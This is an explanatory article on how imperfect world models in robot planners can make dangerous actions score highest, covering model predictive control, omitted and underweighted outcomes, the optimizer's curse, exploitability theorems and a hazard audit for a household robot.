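# How imperfect world models in robot planners affect the safety of chosen actions

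## How a robot planner uses a world model

A robot planner is an algorithm that chooses a robot's next movement by comparing the predicted results of several candidate movements. The predictions come from a world model, which is any model that predicts what follows from an action, whether it is hand-written, learned or generated as code. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines the "world" as the robot plus whatever around it matters to the task. For a table-cleaning robot, that includes the arm, the dishes and the rag. The paper stresses that a world model controls nothing by itself. A planner or some other controller must supply candidate actions and use the predictions.

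Developers also use world models to train control policies on predicted experience and to test policies. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates those uses from planning, in which the robot uses the model while it runs. Planning can prevent a bad movement only if the model predicts the bad result. If the model omits a severe outcome, or underestimates how likely or severe it is, the planner can give the dangerous movement the best score.

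### One planning cycle

In *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects*, Devaraj, Xie and Correll (2026) built a planner that lets a Unitree H1-2 humanoid lean over a table, prop a forearm on it and reach about 50 cm further than it can standing unsupported.

Each cycle begins with an estimate of the robot's current state, including its joint angles, balance and position relative to the table. The robot makes this estimate by combining data from its joint and inertial sensors with data from a head camera that reads printed markers. Every prediction starts from this estimate, so if it is wrong, even a perfect model will give wrong predictions. With the internal sensors alone, the estimated position drifted by 267 mm a minute, or roughly half a metre over a two-minute hold. Adding the markers reduced the drift to 4 mm a minute.

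Next the planner adds random noise to the plan left over from the previous cycle to produce 20 candidate sequences of joint commands, each one second long. It runs all 20 through MuJoCo, a physics simulator that serves here as the world model. Each run is a rollout, meaning a sequence of actions and the states that follow, either predicted by a model or executed in the world. The planner scores each rollout by adding up penalties at every time step, for example for the distance between hand and target, poor balance, or a forearm that hovers above the table. Devaraj and colleagues used 39 penalty terms.

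The robot plans several steps ahead, executes only the first action or actions, then takes a new measurement and plans again. This cycle runs about 34 times a second on a laptop. Engineers call it model predictive control.

Frequent replanning corrects for many small errors, because each new measurement replaces the previous prediction. The humanoid reached its commanded target in 48 of 54 hardware trials. But replanning helps only while a good action remains available. In 4 of 15 attempts at maximum reach, the robot placed its forearm badly and then slowly tipped forward until an emergency stop. Devaraj and colleagues attribute the bad placement to chance in the sampling of candidates, which is a fault in the search and not evidence against the simulator.

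### How the planner finds candidates

Random shooting is the simplest search method. The planner draws many random action sequences and predicts the result of each. It then executes the first action of the sequence with the best predicted result, and draws new sequences at the next step.

The cross-entropy method samples action sequences in rounds. It draws each action from a bell curve, keeps the few best-scoring sequences, shifts and narrows the curve to fit them, and draws again. After several rounds, it returns the centre of the final curve as the plan. A related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages all the sequences, giving more weight to those that score better. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes both as the standard methods for problems with many action dimensions.

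The candidate actions a planner considers determine which parts of its model affect the decision. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, simulated a cart on a track with a wall. When the planner sampled each push independently, the pushes to left and right largely cancelled, and the cart never travelled far enough in the planner's predictions for the wall to matter. Models with and without the wall therefore ranked all candidates identically. When the planner sampled pushes that lasted several steps, the two models led to opposite choices.

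A search can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to the world model. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, placed a simulated point inside a U-shaped trap. Neither the cross-entropy method nor MPPI got it out in any of six runs, because both kept sampling around a plan that looked good locally. Anyone investigating a dangerous action therefore has to check the search before attributing the action to the model's errors.

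### Expected return

Comparing candidates has a standard mathematical form. The state $s_t$ contains everything relevant to the task at time $t$, such as positions, velocities and contacts. The action $a_t$ is the command the robot executes. A transition model $\hat p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state; the hat distinguishes the model's probabilities from the true ones, $p$. A reward $r$ measures what the designer wants, such as progress towards a goal, and a cost $c$ measures what the designer wants to avoid.

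The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards minus its costs. The same actions can lead to different rollouts, so the planner compares expected returns, in which each possible rollout counts in proportion to its probability. Over a horizon of $H$ steps it looks for

$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\max_{a_{0:H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(r(s_t) - c(s_t)\big)\right]$$

and executes $a^*_0$. Some designers also charge for the action itself, to save energy or wear, and some use costs alone and minimise them, as on the humanoid. The score need not be hand-written either: *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys planners that learn it from data.

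The planner computes the expectation under $\hat p$, the model's probabilities, because it has no access to the true ones. Many planners also estimate this expectation crudely. For example, a planner that uses a deterministic simulator relies on a single rollout for each candidate, because the simulator predicts only one future.

### Kinds of world model in use

Physics simulators such as MuJoCo compute motion from explicit quantities like mass, friction and joint position, all of which an engineer can read and change. They are least accurate when objects touch. In the humanoid experiments, the simulated forearm pressed on the table with a median of 182 newtons at the commanded reach, compared with 121 on the real robot, partly because the real shoulder motor reached its limit. Dierking and colleagues, who ran MuJoCo's GPU version for a real Franka arm pushing a T-shaped block, found that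 simulation steps longer than 0.025 seconds let objects sink into each other. The simulator then forced them apart with accelerations that had little to do with friction. Shorter steps avoid this, but simulating the same motion takes longer, which leaves less time for looking ahead.

A latent dynamics model compresses each camera image into an array of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next array. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents one called V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of the picture. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm moved a cup to its target in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Choosing each action took 16 seconds of computation, in which the cross-entropy method evaluated 800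 candidates in each of ten rounds. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that forecasts without pixels require less computation but are harder to inspect.

Action-conditioned video models predict the images themselves. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 44,000 hours of first-person human video, adapted it to particular robots, and produced a fast version that generates 10.81 frames a second. An engineer can watch the predicted video, but it may look convincing and still get the physics wrong. Planning with video models has also been slow. In the *V-JEPA 2* experiments, an older video model, Cosmos, needed four minutes per action while considering a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2. Gao and colleagues also note that robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and that video models trained on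 them often fail to respond to actions the experts never took. Such data can contribute to optimism bias, a model's tendency to predict success for actions that in fact fail.

In the newest kind of world model, a language model writes the simulator as source code, and an ordinary planner uses it to search for actions. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) reports 69.0% mean planning success for such programs, 23.5 points above the strongest earlier code-based method. A gap remained on tasks that involve a lot of pushing, but checking a shortlist of promising plans in a physics engine closed most of it. *EMPIRIC* (2026) keeps the physics engine and adds code only for mechanisms that the engine lacks, which it learns from the robot's own experiments.

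### Three errors that can make a dangerous action look best

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route past a blind corner, worth 10 points, or a slow route worth 6. On 2% of fast trips it hits a person, for which the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 points. The slow route has no collisions. The fast route's true expected return is 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10, so the robot should take the slow route. Three different mistakes would make it choose the fast one instead.

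| Planner's version | Collision probability | Cost of a collision | Expected return, fast route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 1,000 | −10 | slow |
| Omitted outcome | 0% | 1,000 | 10 | fast |
| Underweighted outcome | 0.2% | 1,000 | 8 | fast |
| Underrated harm | 2% | 100 | 8 | fast |

An omitted outcome is one that can happen in the world but has zero probability in the model. An underweighted outcome is one that the model includes but gives too low a probability. An underrated harm is an outcome that the model predicts but whose severity is rated too low.

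Underweighted and omitted outcomes need different remedies. Raising the collision penalty above 2,000 would correct the choice when the model underweights the collision, but not when the model omits it, because any penalty multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. Drawing more rollouts can also reveal a collision only if the model gives it a nonzero probability.

It is easy to omit something from a world model. Aguilar Martín's cart model lacked the few lines of code for the wall, and a deterministic model omits every future except the one it returns. Models that learn from ordinary operation also tend to underweight severe events, because the data contain few of them. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car turning left across traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but whether accelerating is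 defensible may depend on the possibility that a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. A training objective that rewards likely predictions can suppress that possibility.

A planner can underrate harm even when its transition model is perfect. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner scores only how far the final predicted state is from the goal picture, so a glass knocked over on the way counts only to the extent that it changes that final state. Scoring also made a large difference in the humanoid experiments, where the simulator was held fixed. The robot established and kept its forearm brace in 24 of 43 trials with six penalty terms for the forearm support active, and in 15 of 15 with all nine. Those terms concern staying upright rather than injury to a bystander, but a penalty for injury would enter the planner's sum in the same way.

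### Why a low average error is weak evidence

Developers commonly judge a model by its average prediction error, the mean difference between predicted and observed states over test data. Severe cases are rare, so they carry little weight in the average. For the delivery robot, a model that never predicts a collision is correct for 98% of fast trips. The average also ignores harm, so a 2 cm error in a gripper's position counts the same over an empty table as next to someone's hand. Prediction error is irrelevant when the planner underrates a harm, because the prediction is correct and the mistake is in how heavily the planner weighs the harm.

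In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, the model matched the true dynamics bit for bit, except that it left out the wall. With the wall at its furthest position, only 0.24% of randomly driven test runs touched it, about one in 417, so a test set of several hundred runs could easily show no error. There was a modest reward within reach on the left and a larger one beyond the wall on the right. The planner drove right and stayed pinned against the wall in every episode, whereas a planner with the true dynamics went left. This is a case of model exploitation, in which the planner prefers an action because of a model error. Aguilar Martín designed the cart so that the missing wall would matter, so the result doesn't show how often real robots meet such a gap. It does show that a model can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to plan with. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reaches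 the same conclusion for game rules that language models wrote as code, and recommends testing a model on the states that the planner's search visits, or by letting the planner play.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

When a planner's model represents its uncertainty, the source of that uncertainty matters. For the humanoid's forearm on the table, the friction coefficient is about 0.4 with bare aluminium and about 0.8 with a strip of rubber tape. If the planner has no information on whether the tape is there, its uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from too little data, and a light test push could reduce it. Even when the friction is known, two identical commands may end differently because the arm lands on a slightly different spot or the table shakes. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and it remains because the same action can have different outcomes. The formula for expected return can average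 over aleatoric uncertainty if the model's probabilities are right, but epistemic uncertainty puts those probabilities in doubt.

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty in principle, but a running robot may not get useful data in time. Dierking and colleagues had their planner simulate several values of mass and friction in parallel and give more weight to whichever best matched the observed motion. Neither mass nor friction gave a stable signal. Heavy simulated objects barely move, so they can match an observation for the wrong reason, and the planner gradually gave them more weight.

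A world model may also leave out the relevant future altogether, as Ma and colleagues point out. The spread of the model's predictions does not reveal this form of epistemic uncertainty. Calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot add the missing future. For example, if a simulator has no code for a table tipping over, the table will stay upright in every rollout, even if the simulator tries every friction value between 0.4 and 0.8.

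## Why a planner picks the actions its model gets wrong

In an invented example, a robot carrying a parcel can take a short route past the edge of a staircase or a longer route away from it. The short route earns 10 points but has a 2% chance of a fall, which subtracts 1,000 points, so its true expected value is −10. The longer route is safe and earns 6. A model that omits the fall scores the short route at 10, and a model that puts the chance of a fall at 0.2% scores it at 8. Both scores are higher than 6, so with either model the planner sends the robot past the stairs.

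If the model gives the fall a probability $q$, the short route scores $10 - 1000q$, so the planner chooses the safe route, which scores 6, only when $q$ exceeds 0.4%. This threshold is the short route's apparent advantage, 4 points, divided by the 1000 points lost in a fall. A model that estimates 0.5% is wrong by a factor of four, but the planner still chooses the safe route. If the estimate is slightly lower, at 0.3%, the planner chooses the short route and the robot averages −10 points per trip instead of 6.

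The problem gets worse when the planner has more actions to choose from. Suppose the robot can choose among 50 short routes, each past a different stair edge with the same 2% risk, and the model omits the fall at only one of them. The planner scores 49 short routes at −10, the safe route at 6 and the misjudged route at 10. It takes the misjudged route on every trip, although the model is right about 98% of the edges. If the model had instead made one of the routes look too dangerous, the planner would not have chosen it. Choosing the highest score therefore favours actions that the model overrates.

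The planner can also miss the fall even when the model has the probability right, because many planners score a candidate by averaging a limited number of rollouts. If each of 20 rollouts has a 2% chance of containing a fall, there is a 67% chance that none does ($0.98^{20}$), and the short route then scores 10.

### The best score is usually too high

Decision analysts call this selection effect the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Even if the planner's scores are unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero for each candidate, the score of the candidate it chooses will be too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

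Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the score of candidate $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the candidate with the highest score and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'}$$

The first step holds because $i'$ has the highest true value, and the second because $i^*$ has the highest score. Because the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages at least zero.

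The size of the overestimate is easiest to calculate when all candidates are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It is then the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) reduces in this case to

$$n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x)\, dx$$

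where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability.

| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The highest-scoring of 200 equally good plans therefore looks about 2.75 standard deviations better than it is. Doubling the number of plans to 400 increases this overestimate by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

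When all plans are equally good, the chosen plan tends to fall short of its score, but no other plan would have been better. When the plans differ, the planner can pick a worse one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The planner picks the best plan 73% of the time, and the winning score is still 0.54 too high on average. (The original article reported 0.22 because of a simulation error.) With a gap of three standard deviations, the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time and the overestimate shrinks to 0.07.

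Choosing the highest-scoring action does more harm when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, illustrates this with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels are off by random amounts of up to 20 coins. The highest of the nine labels is 60, so anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. A learned world model can produce the same pattern because its predictions tend to be least reliable for movements that are rare in its training data, which makes those movements the most likely to get scores that are far too high.

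Errors that all candidates share are less of a problem. If a model overestimates the battery charge and this adds the same amount to every route's score, the ranking stays the same. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce an example from the 2006 article with two equally good options. Each option's score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The winner's score is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but 50% of the time if they are always the same, in which case it is no longer too high on average.

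The article's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior estimate of the candidate's value. This lowers high scores, especially the noisiest ones. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions for this calculation would come from. That is especially hard to answer for an outcome the model omits, because the spread of the model's own rollouts doesn't reflect it.

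### A cart that drives into a missing wall

Random noise in the scores changes from one planning cycle to the next, so frequent replanning can average some of it out. It can't average out the error from an outcome missing from the model, because that error is the same in every cycle. Aguilar Martín's simulated cart shows the consequences.

The cart has a position $x$ and a speed $v$, and the planner chooses a push $a$ between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). Every tenth of a second the simulation computes

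$$v' = v + 0.1\,(3a - 0.3v), \qquad x' = x + 0.1\,v'$$

In this version, a wall stands at position 8. If $x'$ would reach 8 or more, the cart stops at 8 with zero speed. The planner's model has the same two equations but no wall.

An episode starts near position 0 and lasts 80 steps. The cart earns about 0.3 points per step to the left of −6 and about 1 point per step to the right of 12, with a smooth transition at each edge. The wall keeps the cart from reaching the larger reward. At every step, the planner uses random shooting to compare 200 action sequences.

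With the true dynamics, the planner went left and earned 17.77 points on average, equivalent to 59 steps at the full left-hand reward. When its model omitted the wall, it averaged 0.02 points and hit the wall in all 20 episodes. After the collision, the planner received the cart's true position and speed at every step, but such measurements correct only the state the planner starts from, not its model. The model still predicted that pushing right would carry the cart to the larger reward, so the planner kept pushing right until the episode ended.

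Aguilar Martín also moved the wall to six other positions between 2 and 10, and the planner with the incomplete model hit it in every episode at every position. Random driving touched the wall in 32% of runs when it stood at 2 and in 1.1% when it stood at 8. Testing is more likely to miss a wall that random driving rarely touches, but the planner hit it just as often.

In the original 20 episodes, random pushes earned 0.53 points on average and the planner with the missing wall earned 0.02. Aguilar Martín reran the comparison with 100 episodes and found that the random average depends on a few lucky ones. In a typical episode the random cart earned almost nothing, but in one it reached the left-hand reward and collected 10.58 points. The planner beat random pushes in 86 of the 100 episodes, but its average was lower. The comparison with the true model doesn't depend on a few lucky episodes.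 Over the same 100 episodes, the missing wall lowered the planner's score by 17.72 points on average, nearly everything it could have earned.

Two other simulations gave similar losses. A pendulum lost 19.96 points when its model omitted a hard stop, and a point moving in a plane lost 19.75 when its model omitted two sticky patches. In both, the omitted obstacles lie between the start and the larger reward. Omitting a wall behind the cart from the model would have caused a much smaller loss.

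Planners also find such errors in learned models, even when nobody has designed the rewards to lead them there. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on recorded motion from five simulated systems and planned with them using the cross-entropy method. On four systems, the planner got only slightly less reward than when it used the simulator itself. On the fifth, a humanoid, it found actions that the network predicted would make the body float in mid-air, and planning failed. Training networks to predict more steps ahead kept reducing the prediction error, but beyond a certain point it also reduced the planner's reward on two of the tasks.

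The evidence from real robots is less precise. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which robot arms planned with a learned video model to push objects, fold clothes and use simple tools. It reports that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward, which made performance inconsistent, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

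### How much a wrong region can cost

The loss from a model error depends on whether the planner ever uses the wrong part of the model. A query is one such use, in which the planner looks up what follows from a particular state and action. Let $E$ be the set of states and actions for which the model $\hat f$ differs from the true dynamics $f$. Let $q_{\text{hit}}(E)$ be the probability that at least one query during an episode falls in $E$. If the scale of returns runs from 0 for the worst possible episode to 1 for the best, Aguilar Martín proves that

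$$|J(f) - J(\hat f)| \le q_{\text{hit}}(E)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the planner's return in the real environment when it plans with the true dynamics, and $J(\hat f)$ is its return in the same environment when it plans with the model.

This follows from running the two planners with the same random numbers, so that they draw the same candidates. In an episode where no query falls in $E$, both get the same predictions, choose the same actions, reach the same states and earn the same return. Their returns can differ only in the remaining episodes, which have probability $q_{\text{hit}}(E)$, and there the difference is at most 1.

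The bound concerns the states a planner considers, which may differ from those the robot visits. With the true dynamics, the cart never touched the wall in 20 episodes, but the planner still needed the wall in its model to predict that driving right would fail. Someone who inspected only the states the cart visited could conclude that the wall didn't matter.

The bound guarantees a small loss if the planner rarely queries the region its model gets wrong, but frequent queries only make a large loss possible. With independently sampled pushes, for instance, the cart's rollouts never reached the wall, so leaving the wall out of the model could not cause any loss. In the one configuration of the cross-entropy method that Aguilar Martín tried, rollouts crossed the missing boundary less often than with random shooting, and the loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A narrow search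 is still not a safety measure, because a planner that misses a false reward can also miss a real one or a way around an obstacle.

The bound is weak for learned models because it requires the model to be exactly right outside $E$. Even a tiny difference can change which of 200 candidates ranks first, and the two planners may then follow different trajectories. A neural network is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so $E$ covers almost everything, $q_{\text{hit}}(E)$ is close to 1, and the bound allows any loss. The bound suits simulators and generated code, which can be exact apart from a missing rule.

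### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies errors of any shape, including small errors spread over the whole model. It compares policies, where a policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the true dynamics and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the model, with the same rewards in both cases. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

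$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

In the stair-edge example, let $\pi$ take the safe route and $\pi'$ the short one. Their true values are 6 and −10, but a model that omits the fall gives 6 and 10, which reverses their order. The definition requires only that such a pair exists among the available policies, not that the planner chooses either of them. A model can therefore be exploitable in this sense without causing a particular planner to choose the worse policy.

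The main theorem concerns large policy sets, which contain at least one policy together with all small variations on its action probabilities. On any such set, an imperfect model is exploitable unless the model and the true dynamics rank all the policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof compares the true expected return of each policy with the return the model predicts. At any point in the space of policies, each return has a direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, a further argument shows that they agree across the whole space, and the model then ranks all policies correctly.

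The theorem still applies when a designer considers only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It covers the set of all policies within a given distance of the best achievable return, however small that distance, and the set of policies that choose one action in each state with at least a given probability below 1.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A reversal counts even if the two policies differ by a millionth of a point, and according to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem shows that a model whose imperfections affect the ranking must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies. It doesn't establish how large the reversals are or whether a planner will encounter them.

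Robot planners usually compare a finite list of candidates, such as the humanoid's 20 sequences, and the theorem does not cover finite lists. Finite lists can still be unsafe, since the stair-edge example has only two routes and the model ranks them in the wrong order. For errors in the reward, an earlier result is somewhat reassuring. Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any finite set of policies, some imperfect reward loses part of the true ranking without reversing any of it, for example by turning a preference into a tie.

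*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee holds for errors in the dynamics. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step whatever the dynamics, another never earns any, and the third always falls in between. Every possible model ranks the three correctly, so no model blurs the ranking without reversing it. The counterexample shows that a designer cannot count on finding a harmless imperfect model for every finite set of policies. It doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous, since this one is safe. It is an open question which finite sets permit such a model.

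### How far ahead a planner can safely look

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a result about reversals large enough to matter in practice. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher under the true dynamics and the other scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher under the model. In the stair-edge example, the true gap is 16 points and the gap in the model without the fall is 4 points in the opposite direction, so the model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable for every $\varepsilon$ below 4.

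The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a planner that can observe the state, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. It also discounts rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

The model's error, $\delta$, is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true and predicted next-state probabilities. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If a model omits a 2% chance of falling and is otherwise correct, $\delta$ is 0.02.

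With these definitions, a known result limits the difference between any policy's true value and its value in the model to

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

For a pair to be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, the two gaps must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. But they can't add up to more than $2B$, since each of the two policies contributes an error of at most $B$. So if $B$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, no such pair exists. The value of $h$ at which $B$ equals $\varepsilon$ is called the safe horizon, $H$. Solving for it gives

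$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

If the effective horizon is at most $H$, the model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any set of policies. The bound is tight, meaning that for any longer horizon, the guarantee fails for some pair of models. The same argument shows that the planner loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by choosing the policy its model rates highest.

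For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 1, the most a robot can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta$ is 1% and 101 steps when $\delta$ is 0.01%. A model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the planner look only about nine times further ahead. A simpler, more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

A robot developer will rarely be able to use these numbers as a guarantee. The error $\delta$ is a maximum over every state and action, so a low average error on test data does not limit it. If the true cart stops at position 8 and a deterministic model predicts that it continues, the two share no possible next state and $\delta$ is 1. It would also be 1 if the model misplaced the cart by a millimetre, so even a trivial error can reduce the safe horizon to $1 + \varepsilon$ steps. The theorem also does not cover continuous positions and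 speeds, which most robots have.

Severe harms shrink the safe horizon further because they widen the range of rewards. If rewards per step run from −1,000 for a fall to 10 for success, and the designer can accept reversals of up to 4 points, the tolerance on a scale from 0 to 1 is 4/1,010, or about 0.004. When the model omits the 2% chance of a fall, the safe horizon is then 1.17 steps. The theorem is still useful for explaining how errors build up with distance and why a planner with a poor model should look less far ahead.

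### When a model error is harmless

A planner can tolerate large model errors if the best action still ranks first. With only the two routes to choose from, the stair-edge robot chooses correctly whether its model puts the probability of a fall at 0.5%, 2% or 50%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a model that mixes 70% true dynamics with 30% uniform randomness. This shifts some next-state probabilities by up to 14 percentage points but preserves the entire ranking of the policies in the family considered.

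Aguilar Martín measured how much several model errors reduced the reward the planner earned on the cart. Doubling the drag throughout the model produced a visible error in every random test run but did not reduce the reward, because going left remained the best choice. The missing wall at position 8 was visible in only about 1% of runs but eliminated nearly all the reward. In another variant, the true cart passed through a zone of extra drag that the model lacked, and the planner with this wrong model did better than one with the correct model. The planner with the correct model often predicted the slowdown near the end of its planning horizon and chose the smaller reward on the left, while the other planner continued through the zone to the larger one.

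An error is also harmless if it concerns states that neither the robot nor the planner's rollouts can reach. In the simulation with sticky patches, a point that touches a patch freezes just outside it, so a model can contain any rule for motion inside a patch as long as it predicts the freezing correctly. Which states can be reached depends on where the robot starts and on the rest of the model, so a later change to either can make the error matter.

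A reversed ranking does not always cause physical harm. The cart loses points at the wall, but the simulation includes no damage or injury. Model exploitation also occurs when a delivery robot picks the slower of two empty corridors because its model underestimates the wait at a door, but the robot loses only a few seconds. To judge whether a reversal is dangerous, a developer has to know what happens to the robot and the people around it when it carries out the wrong action.

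Harm can also occur without any reversal. If the true chance of a fall past the stairs were 0.3%, the short route would be worth an average of 10 − 3 = 7 points, more than the safe route's 6. A planner with a perfect model would take the short route and fall about once in 333 trips, because it compares averages. A planner that used conditional value at risk, the average over a stated worst share of outcomes such as the worst 1%, would choose the safe route.

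## Listing the harms a model may omit or underrate

An audit of a robot planner starts with a list of hazards, meaning situations in which the robot could injure someone or damage something. Injury records, incident reports and the robot's operators are good sources. Each entry should be specific enough to check. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) defines each of its 41 household hazards by an action, the objects involved and the properties that make the action dangerous. Wiping a stove burner with a cloth, for example, is a hazard when the burner is hot.

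The auditor then asks five questions about each hazard.

1. Can the model represent it? The auditor can put the simulated robot where the harm should follow and run the model. If a mug pushed past the edge of a table stays at table height, the model omits the fall.
2. How probable does the model make it? As in the staircase example, the figure doesn't have to be exact, only high enough to change the planner's choice.
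3. What cost does the planner assign to it? Many hazards have no cost at all, because the designer scored only progress on the task.
4. Would the state estimate reveal it? A person missing from the estimate is also missing from every rollout.
5. Does the planner use the answer? Another rule may override a predicted danger. To check, the auditor can add the hazard, leave everything else the same, and see whether the chosen action changes.

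### A completed table for a household robot

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm clears a kitchen table. Its simulator treats all objects as solid and unbreakable, and assumes that people keep moving at their current speed. The planner looks two seconds ahead. It charges 1,000 points for hitting a person and otherwise scores only how many dishes reach the dishwasher. An auditor might fill in the table like this:

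| Hazard | Can the model represent it? | Probability in the model | Cost | Would the state estimate reveal it? | Does the planner use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tea spills on someone | No, mugs hold no liquid | 0 | None | No, the camera can't measure heat | No |
| A glass falls and breaks | The fall, but not the breakage | About right for the fall | None | Yes | No, a fall costs nothing |
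| A seated person stands up into the arm's path | No, seated people stay seated | 0 | 1,000 | Only after the person moves | No |
| A child runs out from behind a counter | Only once the child is in view | 0 until then | 1,000 | Not while the counter hides the child | Only at the last moment |
| Someone walks past at a steady speed | Yes | About right | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The designer can deal with the falling glass by adding a penalty for it. Raising the collision penalty won't protect the seated person, because the model omits that collision. The tea takes the most work, because the designer must add both liquid to the simulator and a penalty for spilling it. If the designer adds only the liquid, the planner will choose the same actions as before. To protect the child, the planner must allow for people it can't detect, for example by slowing down near the counter.

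### Why models leave harms out

Learned models often omit failures because robot teams mostly record successful demonstrations. A model trained on thousands of examples of mugs being set down safely has little data on dropped ones. The next section covers measurements of the resulting bias toward predicting success.

Some data are too dangerous to collect. Developers can't let a robot hit people to learn what happens, but they can use stand-ins. To study a crash in which a test car killed a pedestrian, Thatcham Research in the UK repeated the scene on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. Developers can also use written records. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) drew some of its hazards from US emergency-department records. Those records don't involve robots, so a language model had to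 invent the robot's task and the dangerous action. Human reviewers rejected 32.6% of all the generated tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

A model can also lose a harm by predicting an average. Suppose a push knocks a mug off a 75 cm table in 10% of cases and otherwise leaves it there. A model that outputs a single number $m$ for the drop, trained to minimise the squared error, looks for the lowest value of

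$$0.9\,m^2 + 0.1\,(75 - m)^2$$

The minimum is at $m = 7.5$, so the model predicts that the mug will hang 7.5 cm below the tabletop, and a penalty for objects that hit the floor never applies. A model trained on absolute error instead predicts no drop, because the mug usually stays on the table. A model that predicts several outcomes with separate probabilities can avoid both mistakes.

The planner may also miss a harm that happens after its prediction ends. Take a delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared and predicts one second ahead. It needs $v^2/2a = 2.5$ metres to stop, but a one-second rollout at full speed covers only 2 metres. By the time a rollout includes a collision with a person standing still, the robot can no longer stop in time. It would have to predict at least 1.25 seconds ahead, plus its reaction time. Other harms come much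 later. In the household scenes that Farag and colleagues built, about 7 of the 12 hazards in an average scene arise after the robot has finished its task, for example because it left a stove burner on.

Abrupt changes are hard to learn from scattered examples. A mug pushed towards the edge of a table slides a little further with each push until its centre of mass passes the edge, then falls. If the training data contain no pushes near the edge, a neural network may predict that the mug will keep sliding into the air, much as the cart in the previous section drove on through a missing wall.

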